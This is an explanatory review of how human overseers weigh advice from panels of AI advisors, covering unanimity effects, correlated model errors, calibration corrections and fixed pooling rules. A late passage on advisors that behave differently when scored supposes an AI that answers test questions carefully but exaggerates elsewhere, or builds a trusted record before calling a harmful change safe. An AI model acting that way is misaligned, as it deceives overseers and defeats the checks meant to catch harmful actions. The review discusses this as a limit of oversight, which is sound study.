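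The AIs were decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of questions, such as whether a person works more than 40 hours a week. The researchers trained many trees on the same 500 cases and kept only those that got exactly 35 of the 50 test cases right, so every advisor was 70 percent accurate. The trees didn't all make the same mistakes. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote the explanations from the three facts that had most influenced each tree's prediction. The advice didn't include any measure of confidence.

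Three AIs helped more than one on two of the tasks. On the income task, people with three AIs were right 73.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.6 percent for people with one. On the dating task, the median participant was right 68 percent of the time with three AIs and 64 percent with one. The number of AIs made no significant difference on the recidivism task.

Five AIs gave no significant gain over one on any task, though the gain on the dating task came close to significance. Each combination of task and panel size had only about 30 participants, so these results don't prove that five AIs are worse than three.

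#### Comparison with a majority vote

Anyone who copied a single AI on every case would have been right 70 percent of the time. The median participant on the dating task did worse, even with three AIs to consult.

A majority vote is a harder benchmark. Participants' accuracy can differ from the vote's only where their final answer goes against the majority, which happened in 11 percent of income cases with three AIs. Judging from Tsuchiya and Baba's figures on how often people switched, the majority was probably right in about six out of ten of those cases. The vote would then have been right about 76 percent of the time, roughly 2 points more than the participants.

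In the dating task, people went against the panel's majority in 19 percent of cases, and a similar calculation puts the majority's accuracy at about 70 to 75 percent. These estimates are rough because they rely on rounded averages, but they suggest that people would have been at least slightly more accurate if they had always followed the majority.

#### Why five AIs added so little

The trees had learned from the same 500 cases, and their mistakes do not appear to have been independent. People's rates of agreement with unanimous and split panels imply that three trees gave the same answer on about two-thirds of the income cases and a little over half of the dating cases. If their mistakes had been independent, three trees would have given the same answer on only 37 percent of cases, and a majority of three would have been right 78 percent of the time and a majority of five 84 percent.

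This much agreement corresponds to a correlation between the trees' errors of about 0.5 on income and 0.3 on dating. With a correlation of 0.5, three advisors provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and five provide about as much as 1.7. People with five AIs therefore had little more information on income than people with three, however well they combined it. Tsuchiya and Baba emphasize the difficulty of reconciling five opinions more, and their results for split panels give that explanation some support.

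### Unanimous and split panels

Three AIs making a yes/no prediction either all agree or split two to one. The table shows what participants did only in cases where their first answer disagreed with the majority of the AIs.

| | Income | Recidivism | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Switched to a correct majority** | | | |
| Unanimous panel | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Split panel | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| **Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority** | | | |
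| Unanimous panel | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Split panel | 60% | 75% | 65% |

People followed unanimous panels much more often than split ones, which led more of them to give up correct answers when the panel was wrong. On income, people who started with the right answer kept it 21 percent of the time against a unanimous panel, compared with 60 percent against a split one.

People were also poor at telling good unanimous advice from bad. Unanimity made them more willing to follow the panel but no better at judging whether they should. On income, they switched to the panel's answer 90 percent of the time when it was right and 79 percent when it was wrong. On recidivism the figures were 54 and 58 percent, and on dating 59 and 68 percent.

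Some extra willingness is justified. If advisors are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, opposing votes cancel out, and only the majority's lead counts. If each advisor is right with probability p and the majority leads by m votes, then:

probability that the majority is right = pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ)

If three advisors are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently, a unanimous answer is right 93 percent of the time and a two-to-one majority only 70 percent. Unanimity is weaker evidence when advisors tend to make the same errors. The trees were unanimous so often that many of their agreements must have come from shared errors or from cases that were easy for all of them.

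The panel's advice also affected people's confidence, which rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 6 when the advice was unanimous and fell by about 0.2 points when it was split.

#### Pressure or evidence?

People might follow a unanimous panel because it seems more likely to be right or because they feel uncomfortable being the only one to disagree. Some participants described social pressure. One wrote, "When the AI panels formed a majority, I felt I had to go along." Others said they had simply counted votes.

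Most of the evidence favors the first explanation. Participants advised by three or five AIs gave them average pushiness ratings of only 1.1 to 1.6 out of 6, about the same as participants advised by one. In the second study, the researchers gave three AIs human faces, names and a conversational style, and 88 new participants saw their advice. These changes, which might have been expected to increase social pressure, made no significant difference to accuracy or to how much people relied on the panel.

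The number of advisors may matter more when there is no correct answer. *The More, the Stronger?* reports an experiment in which people discussed two paintings with either one or five AI agents, and five agents shifted their opinions significantly more. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, by contrast, people did not consistently rely more on larger panels. Five agents can also offer more arguments than one, so the larger shift may not have come from social pressure.

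#### One dissenter, or two

People's accuracy improved on all three tasks when a panel of five split four to one, but it did not improve significantly on any of them when the panel split three to two.

Tsuchiya and Baba found that a single dissenting AI made people less likely to follow the majority, and they recommend drawing attention to minority views. In recidivism cases, people whose first answer differed from the majority's switched 67 percent of the time when all five AIs agreed, 38 percent when one dissented and 21 percent when two did. But reducing the majority's influence didn't always help, since a dissenter is useful only if people can tell when it is right. In the same cases, people ended with the right answer 67 percent of the time after unanimous advice and only 37 percent after four-to-one advice.

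The researchers attribute the poor results after three-to-two splits to confusion. By the formula, a three-to-two majority is as reliable as a two-to-one majority, because both lead by one vote. People's accuracy improved after two-to-one advice on every task, so something other than the size of the lead seems to explain the poor results with five AIs.

The cases may explain part of the difference. If most of the available trees favor the same answer, a random panel of three will still sometimes include one that disagrees. A random panel of five is less likely to include two, so three-to-two splits come disproportionately from cases that divide the whole pool. The majority may have been little better than chance on those cases, so people would have gained little by following it.

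Overseers with large panels can expect frequent disagreement. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often independent advisors appear divided, meaning that at least two are on each side. With 20 advisors who are each right 90 percent of the time, the panel looks divided on about 61 percent of questions, even though the majority is almost certain to be right.

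An overseer who treats every such split as a warning will waste a lot of effort, but the size of the lead still indicates how likely the majority is to be right. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, 14 advisors are each right 70 percent of the time. Their majority is right about 94 percent of the time overall, but only about 85 percent of the time when they split eight to six.

### Agreement inside one AI system

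Tsuchiya and Baba compared split panels with unanimous ones, so their results can't show how much agreement increased people's use of the advice and how much disagreement reduced it. Separating the two effects requires a group that sees the same advice without knowing whether its sources agreed.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) studied agreement and conflict between the parts of a single AI system. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, a language model, judged each price three times, once from the photographs, once from the technical details and once from both together. All participants saw the combined verdict. Half also saw the two separate verdicts, which agreed on eight of each person's 16 cars and conflicted on the other eight.

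The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore gave no information about whether the advice was correct.

| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdicts agree** | | |
| Followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
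| **Verdicts conflict** | | |
| Followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People were more willing to follow the advice when they saw that the verdicts agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong, but seeing a conflict had almost no effect. Mishra and colleagues had instead predicted that people would benefit most from the separate verdicts when they conflicted.

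People's accuracy still rose by 3.8 points on the cars where the verdicts agreed, because they followed the AI more often and it was right three times out of four. With a less accurate AI, the same change could have made their decisions worse. Explanations also led people to follow correct advice more often but had no clear effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. Even people who saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations were right only 67 percent of the time, so they would have done better by copying the AI.

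This result may not apply elsewhere. Outside the experiment, agreement between two kinds of evidence often makes a conclusion more likely to be right. Nobody told participants that this wasn't true here, what a conflict meant, or which verdicts were right. The photographs usually led the model to call the price reasonable, so a conflict may not have seemed like much of a warning.

But people had good reason to be cautious about the agreement, because the two separate verdicts came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake twice. An overseer would get similarly weak confirmation from two chatbots that use the same underlying model.

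### How often language models make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent opinions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong answers would have matched 33 percent of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and questions that mostly had more answer options, the models chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

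Models from the same company were more likely to make the same mistakes. More accurate models also had more mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An overseer who replaces every advisor with a better model may therefore get advisors that make fewer mistakes but are more likely to make the same ones.

Later papers found that models also share errors in other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

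The forecasting figure probably overstates how similarly the models reason, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But surprises affect human forecasters in the same way, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives their typical correlations as only 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from other research, so the comparison is approximate.

#### What this does to a vote

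When a panel's members share errors, its majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven families on three sets of questions about language. In two, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the better explanation for a sequence of events. The table compares majority votes with the best single model, both for this panel and for the 15 models in the test of Colombian law.

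| Test | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing an explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vote, because the researchers identified the best model after seeing the results, while an overseer would have to know beforehand which one to trust. The weaker models in each panel also lower the vote's accuracy. But if the models' errors had been independent, nine or 15 votes should easily have overcome both disadvantages. On the first set of sentence pairs, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that the vote would have been about 94 percent accurate with independent errors.

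Shared errors also make unanimous agreement less reassuring. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions in that set, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Unanimous answers were therefore right about 91 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the majority vote overall. Agreement was still useful evidence, but nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority judgment of 100 people who had read the same sentences, and some of those questions were debatable.

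Correlations between pairs of models can still understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and counted the questions that all of them got wrong. If every model fails on 10 percent of the questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 90 percent of the time. On math, programming and science questions without answer options, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as expected from the correlations between pairs.

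When the science questions came with answer options, at least one of the 67 models was right on nearly every question, perhaps partly because some were bound to guess correctly. On the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4 percent of the time, but the vote was right only 84.3 percent of the time. The right answer is often among the panel's answers, but an overseer who sees 12 models agree on a different one has no obvious way to identify it.

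The errors of Tsuchiya and Baba's decision trees had correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, compared with an average of 0.39 for the nine language models on the first set of sentence pairs. In this respect, the trees were a reasonable stand-in for a panel of language models. They were less realistic in that each tree gave only one prediction, with a short explanation written by a language model, whereas a language model can write a long argument, answer questions about it and give a confidence level.

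### Choosing between AI advisors

Overseers also have to decide which AI systems to consult. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with 121 people and eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Participants answered a questionnaire about their values, then read replies from three AI advisors and chose which one they would ask.

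The advisors differed in whether their recommendations and reasons matched the person's values. For someone who cared more about other people than about achievement, one advisor recommended going to the party for the friend's sake, and another recommended going because it would help the person's career. The third appealed to the friend's interests but recommended staying home to work.

People chose this third kind of advisor most often, in 40 percent of cases, 8 percentage points more than the advisor that matched both their reasons and their decision and 10 points more than the one that matched only their decision. This seems to conflict with Jaquiery and Yeung's finding that people who get no feedback prefer advisors who agree with them. However, Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire. Someone who valued friendship might still have wanted to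 stay home and work, in which case the third advisor agreed with them completely.

The preference also weakened when participants imagined giving the advisors work to do, and they shifted toward the advisor that matched both their reasons and their decision, though no advisor was a consistent favorite. Participants rejected all three advisors in 12 percent of choices when the task was to give advice, and in 38 percent when the advisor would act on their behalf. People may therefore be willing to consult an AI that they wouldn't trust to act alone.

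People's choices in these dilemmas suggest that they consider an advisor's reasons as well as its conclusion. The choices can't show whether people pick accurate advisors, because the dilemmas had no correct answers. An overseer choosing between AI systems might prefer the one whose explanations sound most like the overseer's own thinking, even if another is right more often.

### Advisors that differ in stated confidence

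No published experiment appears to have shown people several AI advisors side by side with different stated levels of confidence. Tsuchiya and Baba varied the number of advisors and how human they seemed. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, varied how many of three AI agents disagreed with each of 127 participants. Park and colleagues varied the advisors' reasons and recommendations, but all three of their advisors argued confidently.

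The closest evidence comes from experiments by Zonca and colleagues, where people gave more weight to more confident advisors, and by Steyvers and colleagues, where people gave more weight to confidently worded answers. But neither team asked people to choose between a confident advisor and a hesitant one on the same question.

It is therefore only an inference that an overseer who lacks track records would follow the most confident of several AI advisors. Unlike participants in the single-advisor experiments, an overseer with a panel can also compare the advisors' confidence directly, and may find that a majority opposes the most confident one.

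Suppose yes and no are equally likely before any advice. One AI advisor is 95 percent sure the answer is yes, and two others are each 70 percent sure it is no. The right conclusion depends on facts about the advisors that the overseer may not know.

| What is true of the advisors | Best answer | Probability that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| All are well calibrated and their errors are independent | Yes | 78% |
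| The confident advisor is really right only 75% of the time | No | 64% |
| As in the row above, and the other two always make the same mistakes | Yes | 56% |

In the first row, the confident advisor gives odds of 19 to 1 for yes, and the other two together give about 5.4 to 1 for no, so yes wins. In the second, the confident advisor's claim counts as only 3 to 1, so no wins. In the third, the two doubters count as a single advisor giving about 2.3 to 1 for no, so yes narrowly wins.

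An overseer who always followed the most confident advisor would get the second case wrong, and one who always followed the majority would get the other two wrong. The experiments on unanimous panels suggest that agreement strongly influences people, and those on single advisors suggest that confidence also influences them. Neither set of experiments shows which influence would be stronger when they conflict.

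The participants also differed from overseers. Most were online workers doing short, unfamiliar tasks, often for a fixed payment, and they had no responsibility for the outcome. An overseer may know the subject well, have time to check the facts and face serious consequences for a mistake, which could make them more critical of a confident or unanimous panel. But an overseer who has to approve hundreds of AI actions a day might check each one less carefully than the participants did, since many participants had to read every explanation closely enough to answer questions about it.

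## Combining advice by a fixed rule

An overseer who combines AI advice by impression must decide in each case how much to trust each advisor. The overseer can instead decide this once, before any advice arrives, and combine the advice with a fixed formula, such as a plain average. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call the first method clinical and the second mechanical.

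Suppose three AI advisors estimate the probability that a software change is safe, meaning that nobody will have to reverse it within 30 days. Their answers are 0.95, 0.30 and 0.35. An overseer who follows the most confident advisor will call the change safe. One who follows the majority will call it unsafe, because two of the three put the probability below one half. The average is 0.53, which is narrowly on the safe side. An overseer who picks a method after seeing the figures can get either verdict, so the rule has to come first. The whole procedure has five steps:

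1. Each advisor gives a probability for the same checkable question without seeing the others' answers, and the overseer records it.
2. The overseer corrects each figure for the advisor's track record.
3. A rule chosen in advance combines the corrected figures.
4. The overseer accepts the result, or overrides it and writes down why.
5. When the outcome becomes clear, the overseer adds it to the records.

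### Correcting stated confidence from records

Suppose that changes the first advisor rated 95 percent likely to be safe have proved safe only 65 percent of the time. The overseer should then read its 0.95 as 0.65. If the other two advisors' figures match their records, the average falls from 0.53 to 0.43 and the verdict changes from safe to unsafe.

A correction like this needs enough past cases, because the overseer could learn almost nothing from two safe changes out of three. Twenty cases are enough for this verdict. If the 65 percent comes from 13 safe changes out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 82 percent, but the average stays below one half unless the true rate is above 85 percent. An advisor that good would have 13 or fewer safe changes out of 20 only about 2 percent of the time.

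One compromise is to count the advisor's stated figure as some number of past cases, say 10. With 13 safe changes out of 20, the corrected figure is (10 × 0.95 + 13) / 30, or 0.75, and the average of the three advisors is 0.47. With two out of three, the corrected figure is 0.88 and the average is 0.51, so the verdict stays "safe" until more evidence comes in. The overseer must use judgment to choose the number 10, and should fix it beforehand too.

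Records can also correct a bias that all the advisors share. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on average overestimated the probability of events by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points respectively. Someone who knew this could lower all three forecasts before combining them.

### Pooling by log-odds

A plain average treats the step from 0.50 to 0.54 as equal to the step from 0.95 to 0.99. In terms of odds, the first step is small and the second is very large, from 19 to 1 up to 99 to 1. Some rules therefore average the logarithms of the odds:

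log-odds = ln(probability / (1 − probability))

A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0. Higher probabilities have positive log-odds, and lower ones have negative log-odds. The three advisors' probabilities convert to log-odds of 2.94, −0.85 and −0.62, which average 0.49, or a probability of 0.62. If the first advisor had given 0.65 instead of 0.95, the first log-odds value would be 0.62 and the average would be −0.28. The pooled probability would then be 0.43, the same as the plain average of the probabilities to two decimals.

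Log-odds pooling gives extreme claims more influence than plain averaging does, so an advisor's overconfidence does more damage if it isn't corrected. Had the first advisor said 0.99, the plain average would have risen only to 0.55, but the log-odds result would have risen to 0.74. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, notes that people who recommend log-odds pooling assume the forecasters are well calibrated and independent. When Douven combined uncorrected forecasts from 15 language models, log-odds pooling did worse than the plain average.

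Averaging log-odds never gives a result more extreme than the most extreme advisor's estimate. This is sensible if the advisors rely on much the same evidence. If each relied on separate evidence, and safe and unsafe were equally likely beforehand, the overseer should add the log-odds instead, which is the same as multiplying the odds. With the corrected figures, adding gives 0.30. Most panels of AI advisors probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and here both methods lead to the same verdict.

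### When two advisors share errors

The second and third advisors may agree because they run on the same model. If they always make the same mistakes, the overseer should merge them into one advisor at 0.325 before combining them with the first. The corrected average is then (0.65 + 0.325) / 2, or 0.49, which is close to even odds.

Partial overlap calls for a weight in between. If the second and third advisors' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the two count as 1.25 independent advisors under the formula for shared errors given earlier. Weighting their joint figure by 1.25 and the first advisor's by 1 gives 0.47. This assumes that the first advisor is about as accurate as each of the others and that its errors are independent of theirs.

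| Rule | Figures as stated | First advisor corrected to 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the most confident | 0.95, safe | 0.30, unsafe |
| Majority | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Median | 0.35, unsafe | 0.35, unsafe |
| Average | 0.53, safe | 0.43, unsafe |
| Average of log-odds | 0.62, safe | 0.43, unsafe |
| Merge the second and third, then average | 0.64, safe | 0.49, unsafe |

After the correction, the second advisor is the most confident, since it is 70 percent sure that the change is unsafe. The correction matters more than the choice of rule, because all six rules agree once the overseer has made it.

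An overseer can also avoid some of the overlap by choosing advisors that differ from one another. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tried every way of dividing five forecasts among a set of models and found that the best division used four models.

The table uses one half as the cutoff, which is right only if both mistakes are equally bad. If releasing a harmful change is nine times as bad as delaying a safe one, the overseer should release only when the probability of safety is above 0.9. At that cutoff, every rule in the table blocks the change except the one that uses the most confident advisor's stated figure. The same issue arises in medicine, where *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that doctors and formulas probably differ because they use different thresholds.

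### Removing the gain from overclaiming

Advisors who compete for customers can win by sounding surer than their rivals. Scoring them by squared error, as the Brier score does, changes that incentive. Suppose the first advisor's own best estimate is 0.65. Its expected penalty depends on what it says:

- If it says 0.65: 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65² = 0.2275
- If it says 0.95: 0.65 × 0.05² + 0.35 × 0.95² = 0.3175

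Overclaiming lowers the penalty a little when the change is safe and raises it a lot when it isn't. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the exaggeration, (0.95 − 0.65)². The same is true of any estimate:

expected penalty = estimate × (1 − estimate) + (stated figure − estimate)²

The advisor can't change the first part by what it says, and the second part is zero only if it reports its honest estimate.

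The incentive works only if the advisor's reward depends on its score rather than on outscoring a rival. Suppose two advisors both estimate a 0.65 probability that a change is safe, and the overseer keeps whichever scores better on the next case. An advisor that says 0.95 will beat its honest rival whenever the change is safe, which happens 65 percent of the time. Scoring over many cases removes most of this advantage. Scoring also can't correct an advisor that sincerely but wrongly believes the probability is 0.95, so the overseer still needs to adjust its figures using the records.

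### Do rules beat human combination?

Much of the evidence comes from hiring and university admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples in which both experts and formulas had combined information about applicants. The formulas' predictions correlated with later job performance at 0.44 on average, and the experts' at 0.28. For grades, the averages were 0.58 and 0.48. For other measures of academic success, they were nearly equal, at 0.47 and 0.46. In many of the studies, the experts had more information than the formula did.

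Kuncel and colleagues attribute the gap largely to inconsistency. An expert may give a test score a lot of weight for one applicant and little for the next, usually without good reason. A formula that applies the expert's typical weights to every applicant therefore tends to predict better than the expert.

Fischer and Harvey (1999), in *Combining forecasts*, found the same inconsistency in people who combined other forecasters' predictions. When told the outcome after each attempt, they learned to weight the forecasters appropriately, but random variation in their answers kept them from doing significantly better than a plain average. A formula built from their own weights did beat the average. *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts*, an older comparison on 68 monthly data series, also found that averaging was far better than combining judgmental forecasts unsystematically.

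But Fischer and Harvey's participants beat the average when they saw each forecaster's typical error, updated every period. Zonca and colleagues found that showing people an advisor's accuracy barely helped. The results may differ because Zonca's participants were combining the advice with their own answers, which people tend to favor. An overseer who has good records and no prior opinion might do well without a formula.

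#### Rules for combining AI forecasts

Weights based on advisors' track records can do better than equal weights. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested 1,121 pairs of AI forecasters, each against a stronger model outside the pair. With weights fitted to half of the questions, 28 percent of the pairs matched or beat the stronger model on the other half, compared with 6 percent with equal weights. The researchers split the questions at random, whereas an overseer would have to fit the weights to past questions.

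Douven's test was closer to an overseer's position. The weights came from 160 older questions, and the 94 test questions were all settled after the models' training data ended. The weighted combination had a Brier score of 0.241, against 0.313 for the plain average. Answering 50 percent to every question, which requires no knowledge, would have scored 0.25, so the plain average did worse than that baseline and the weighted combination did only slightly better. The weighted combination was closer to the truth than the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its lead came from large gains on a few of them.

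Clemen (1989) observed in a review of the forecasting literature that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. However, a single advisor can do better than a combination. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested predictions about new ventures and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone did better than every average and vote the researchers tried. Following only Gemini would also have been a fixed rule, but an overseer would have had to know beforehand which model to choose.

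#### A rule that includes people

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between a fixed rule and human use of AI advice. Under the rule, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The result always matches a majority vote of the three, but the second person judges only the disputed cases.

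The researchers applied the rule to more than 41,000 existing human judgments from 10 datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. In all 10, the rule was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 points overall. The table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | Person sees the AI's advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
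| AI right: final answer correct | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer correct | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answers whether the AI was right or wrong. The rule made better use of the AI's correct answers but also accepted more of its wrong ones. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. Across all the cases where the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice. An overseer who mainly wants protection against rare AI mistakes might reasonably prefer to have people weigh the advice themselves, even though that is less accurate overall.

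The rule also needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, so part of its advantage may come from the extra human work. The rule did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons, all on spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51 percent of the time.

The strongest evidence against rules in general comes from medicine. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors with formulas for predicting how patients would fare. In 124 comparisons of how well each separated high-risk from low-risk patients, formulas did significantly better in 25 percent, doctors did significantly better in 28 percent, and the rest showed no significant difference. Most of the studies had a high risk of bias. Formulas did better in the four studies that compared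 calibration, and an overseer needs calibrated probabilities when a decision depends on a cutoff.

### Accepting and overriding the rule's answer

A rule improves decisions only if people use its answer, and they may discount it like any other advice. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) compared people who could see a statistical model's forecast with people who couldn't, during an eight-month forecasting tournament. Those who could see it gave their own prior view an estimated weight of 0.86 and the model's forecast 0.14. People trusted the models less after seeing them do badly. Discounting the models often did little harm, because the models were not reliably better than the forecasters.

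Acceptance can also vary with trust from one case to the next. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors made diagnoses with a simulated AI and reported their trust in it after each one. When their trust was low, doctors who had first disagreed with a correct AI diagnosis rejected it 68 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent otherwise. When their trust was high, they switched to wrong diagnoses 26 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent otherwise. Showing people reasons for the AI's answer when trust was low, and reasons against it when trust was high, reduced both kinds of mistake. An overseer's screen could likewise show reasons for or against a rule's answer, depending on the overseer's trust in the rule.

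Overseers still need the power to override the rule, because no rule includes everything relevant. Harvey (2005), in *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts*, says that adjustments to a forecast are more likely to succeed when the person making them is an expert, knows something the forecast left out, and keeps records of how past adjustments turned out. Harvey also recommends having more than one person estimate the size of the adjustment.

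In the software example, the overseer might discover that the second and third advisors had reviewed an older version of the change. That would be a good reason to override the 0.43 and ask for new estimates, because the rule didn't account for it. It would be a mistake to override the figure because the first advisor seems very sure, since the rule already includes a corrected version of that advisor's confidence.

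Recording the reason for each override lets the overseer check later whether overriding helps. If the rule would have been right in 26 of 40 overridden cases, the overseer should override less often, or at least stop accepting the kinds of reason that keep leading to mistakes. But the check requires outcomes for both choices, and a blocked change has no outcome. Running some blocked changes in an isolated copy of the system would supply some of the missing outcomes.

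### Where rules fail

A new advisor has no track record to base a formula on. Kuncel and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that a formula doesn't need local data, since its designer can take weights from published research or from several experts' judgments. An overseer can likewise start with equal weights, or test the advisors on questions with known answers. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* describes the classical model, a method for combining experts' judgments that scores experts on both their calibration and how informative their answers are.

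**Rare, high-stakes decisions.** To be 95 percent confident that an advisor is wrong less than once in 1,000 times when it calls an action safe, an overseer needs about 3,000 such cases without a failure. The Brier score does little to discourage overconfidence about failures this rare. An advisor that puts the chance that an action is safe at 0.99 but reports 0.999 understates the risk tenfold, yet its expected penalty rises by only 0.00008. For a decision that could do irreversible damage, a hard limit, such as requiring a tested backup, is safer than relying on any pooled probability.

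**Changed models.** Kuncel and colleagues answer the objection that circumstances change by noting that what makes a good employee has stayed much the same for decades. But a company can replace an AI model overnight, and the old correction may then be wrong. For example, if the new version's 0.95 really means 95 percent, reading it as 0.65 will block safe changes. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement between AI and human markers was specific to the model, the prompt and the institution, so even rewording the request could make an advisor's record out of date.

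Old cases can mislead even when a model stays the same, because the model may have learned the outcomes in training. In Douven's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70 percent of the questions settled before its training data ended and 44 percent of those settled later. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place among the 15 models to ninth on the newer questions. An overseer should therefore build records only from cases settled after each model's training.

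**Advisors that behave differently when scored.** An advisor's record predicts its future advice only if it behaves the same way on the cases that matter as on the cases already scored. An AI system that could recognize test questions might answer them carefully and exaggerate elsewhere. One with a hidden aim could give honest estimates on hundreds of routine changes, earn a high weight, and then call a harmful change safe. Scoring real cases, chosen at random after the advice is given, would make the first problem less likely. It wouldn't prevent the second, because the record would contain only honest estimates until the harmful case arrived.

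**Reasons and plans.** A rule can't average two database designs or two explanations of a fault. The overseer can sometimes break such advice into questions with checkable answers, such as how likely each design is to lose data, and pool the advisors' answers. Reasons can also matter more than the probabilities attached to them. If the third advisor writes that the change deletes the only backup, the overseer can check the code, and if the claim is true, the change is unsafe whatever the advisors' average probability was.
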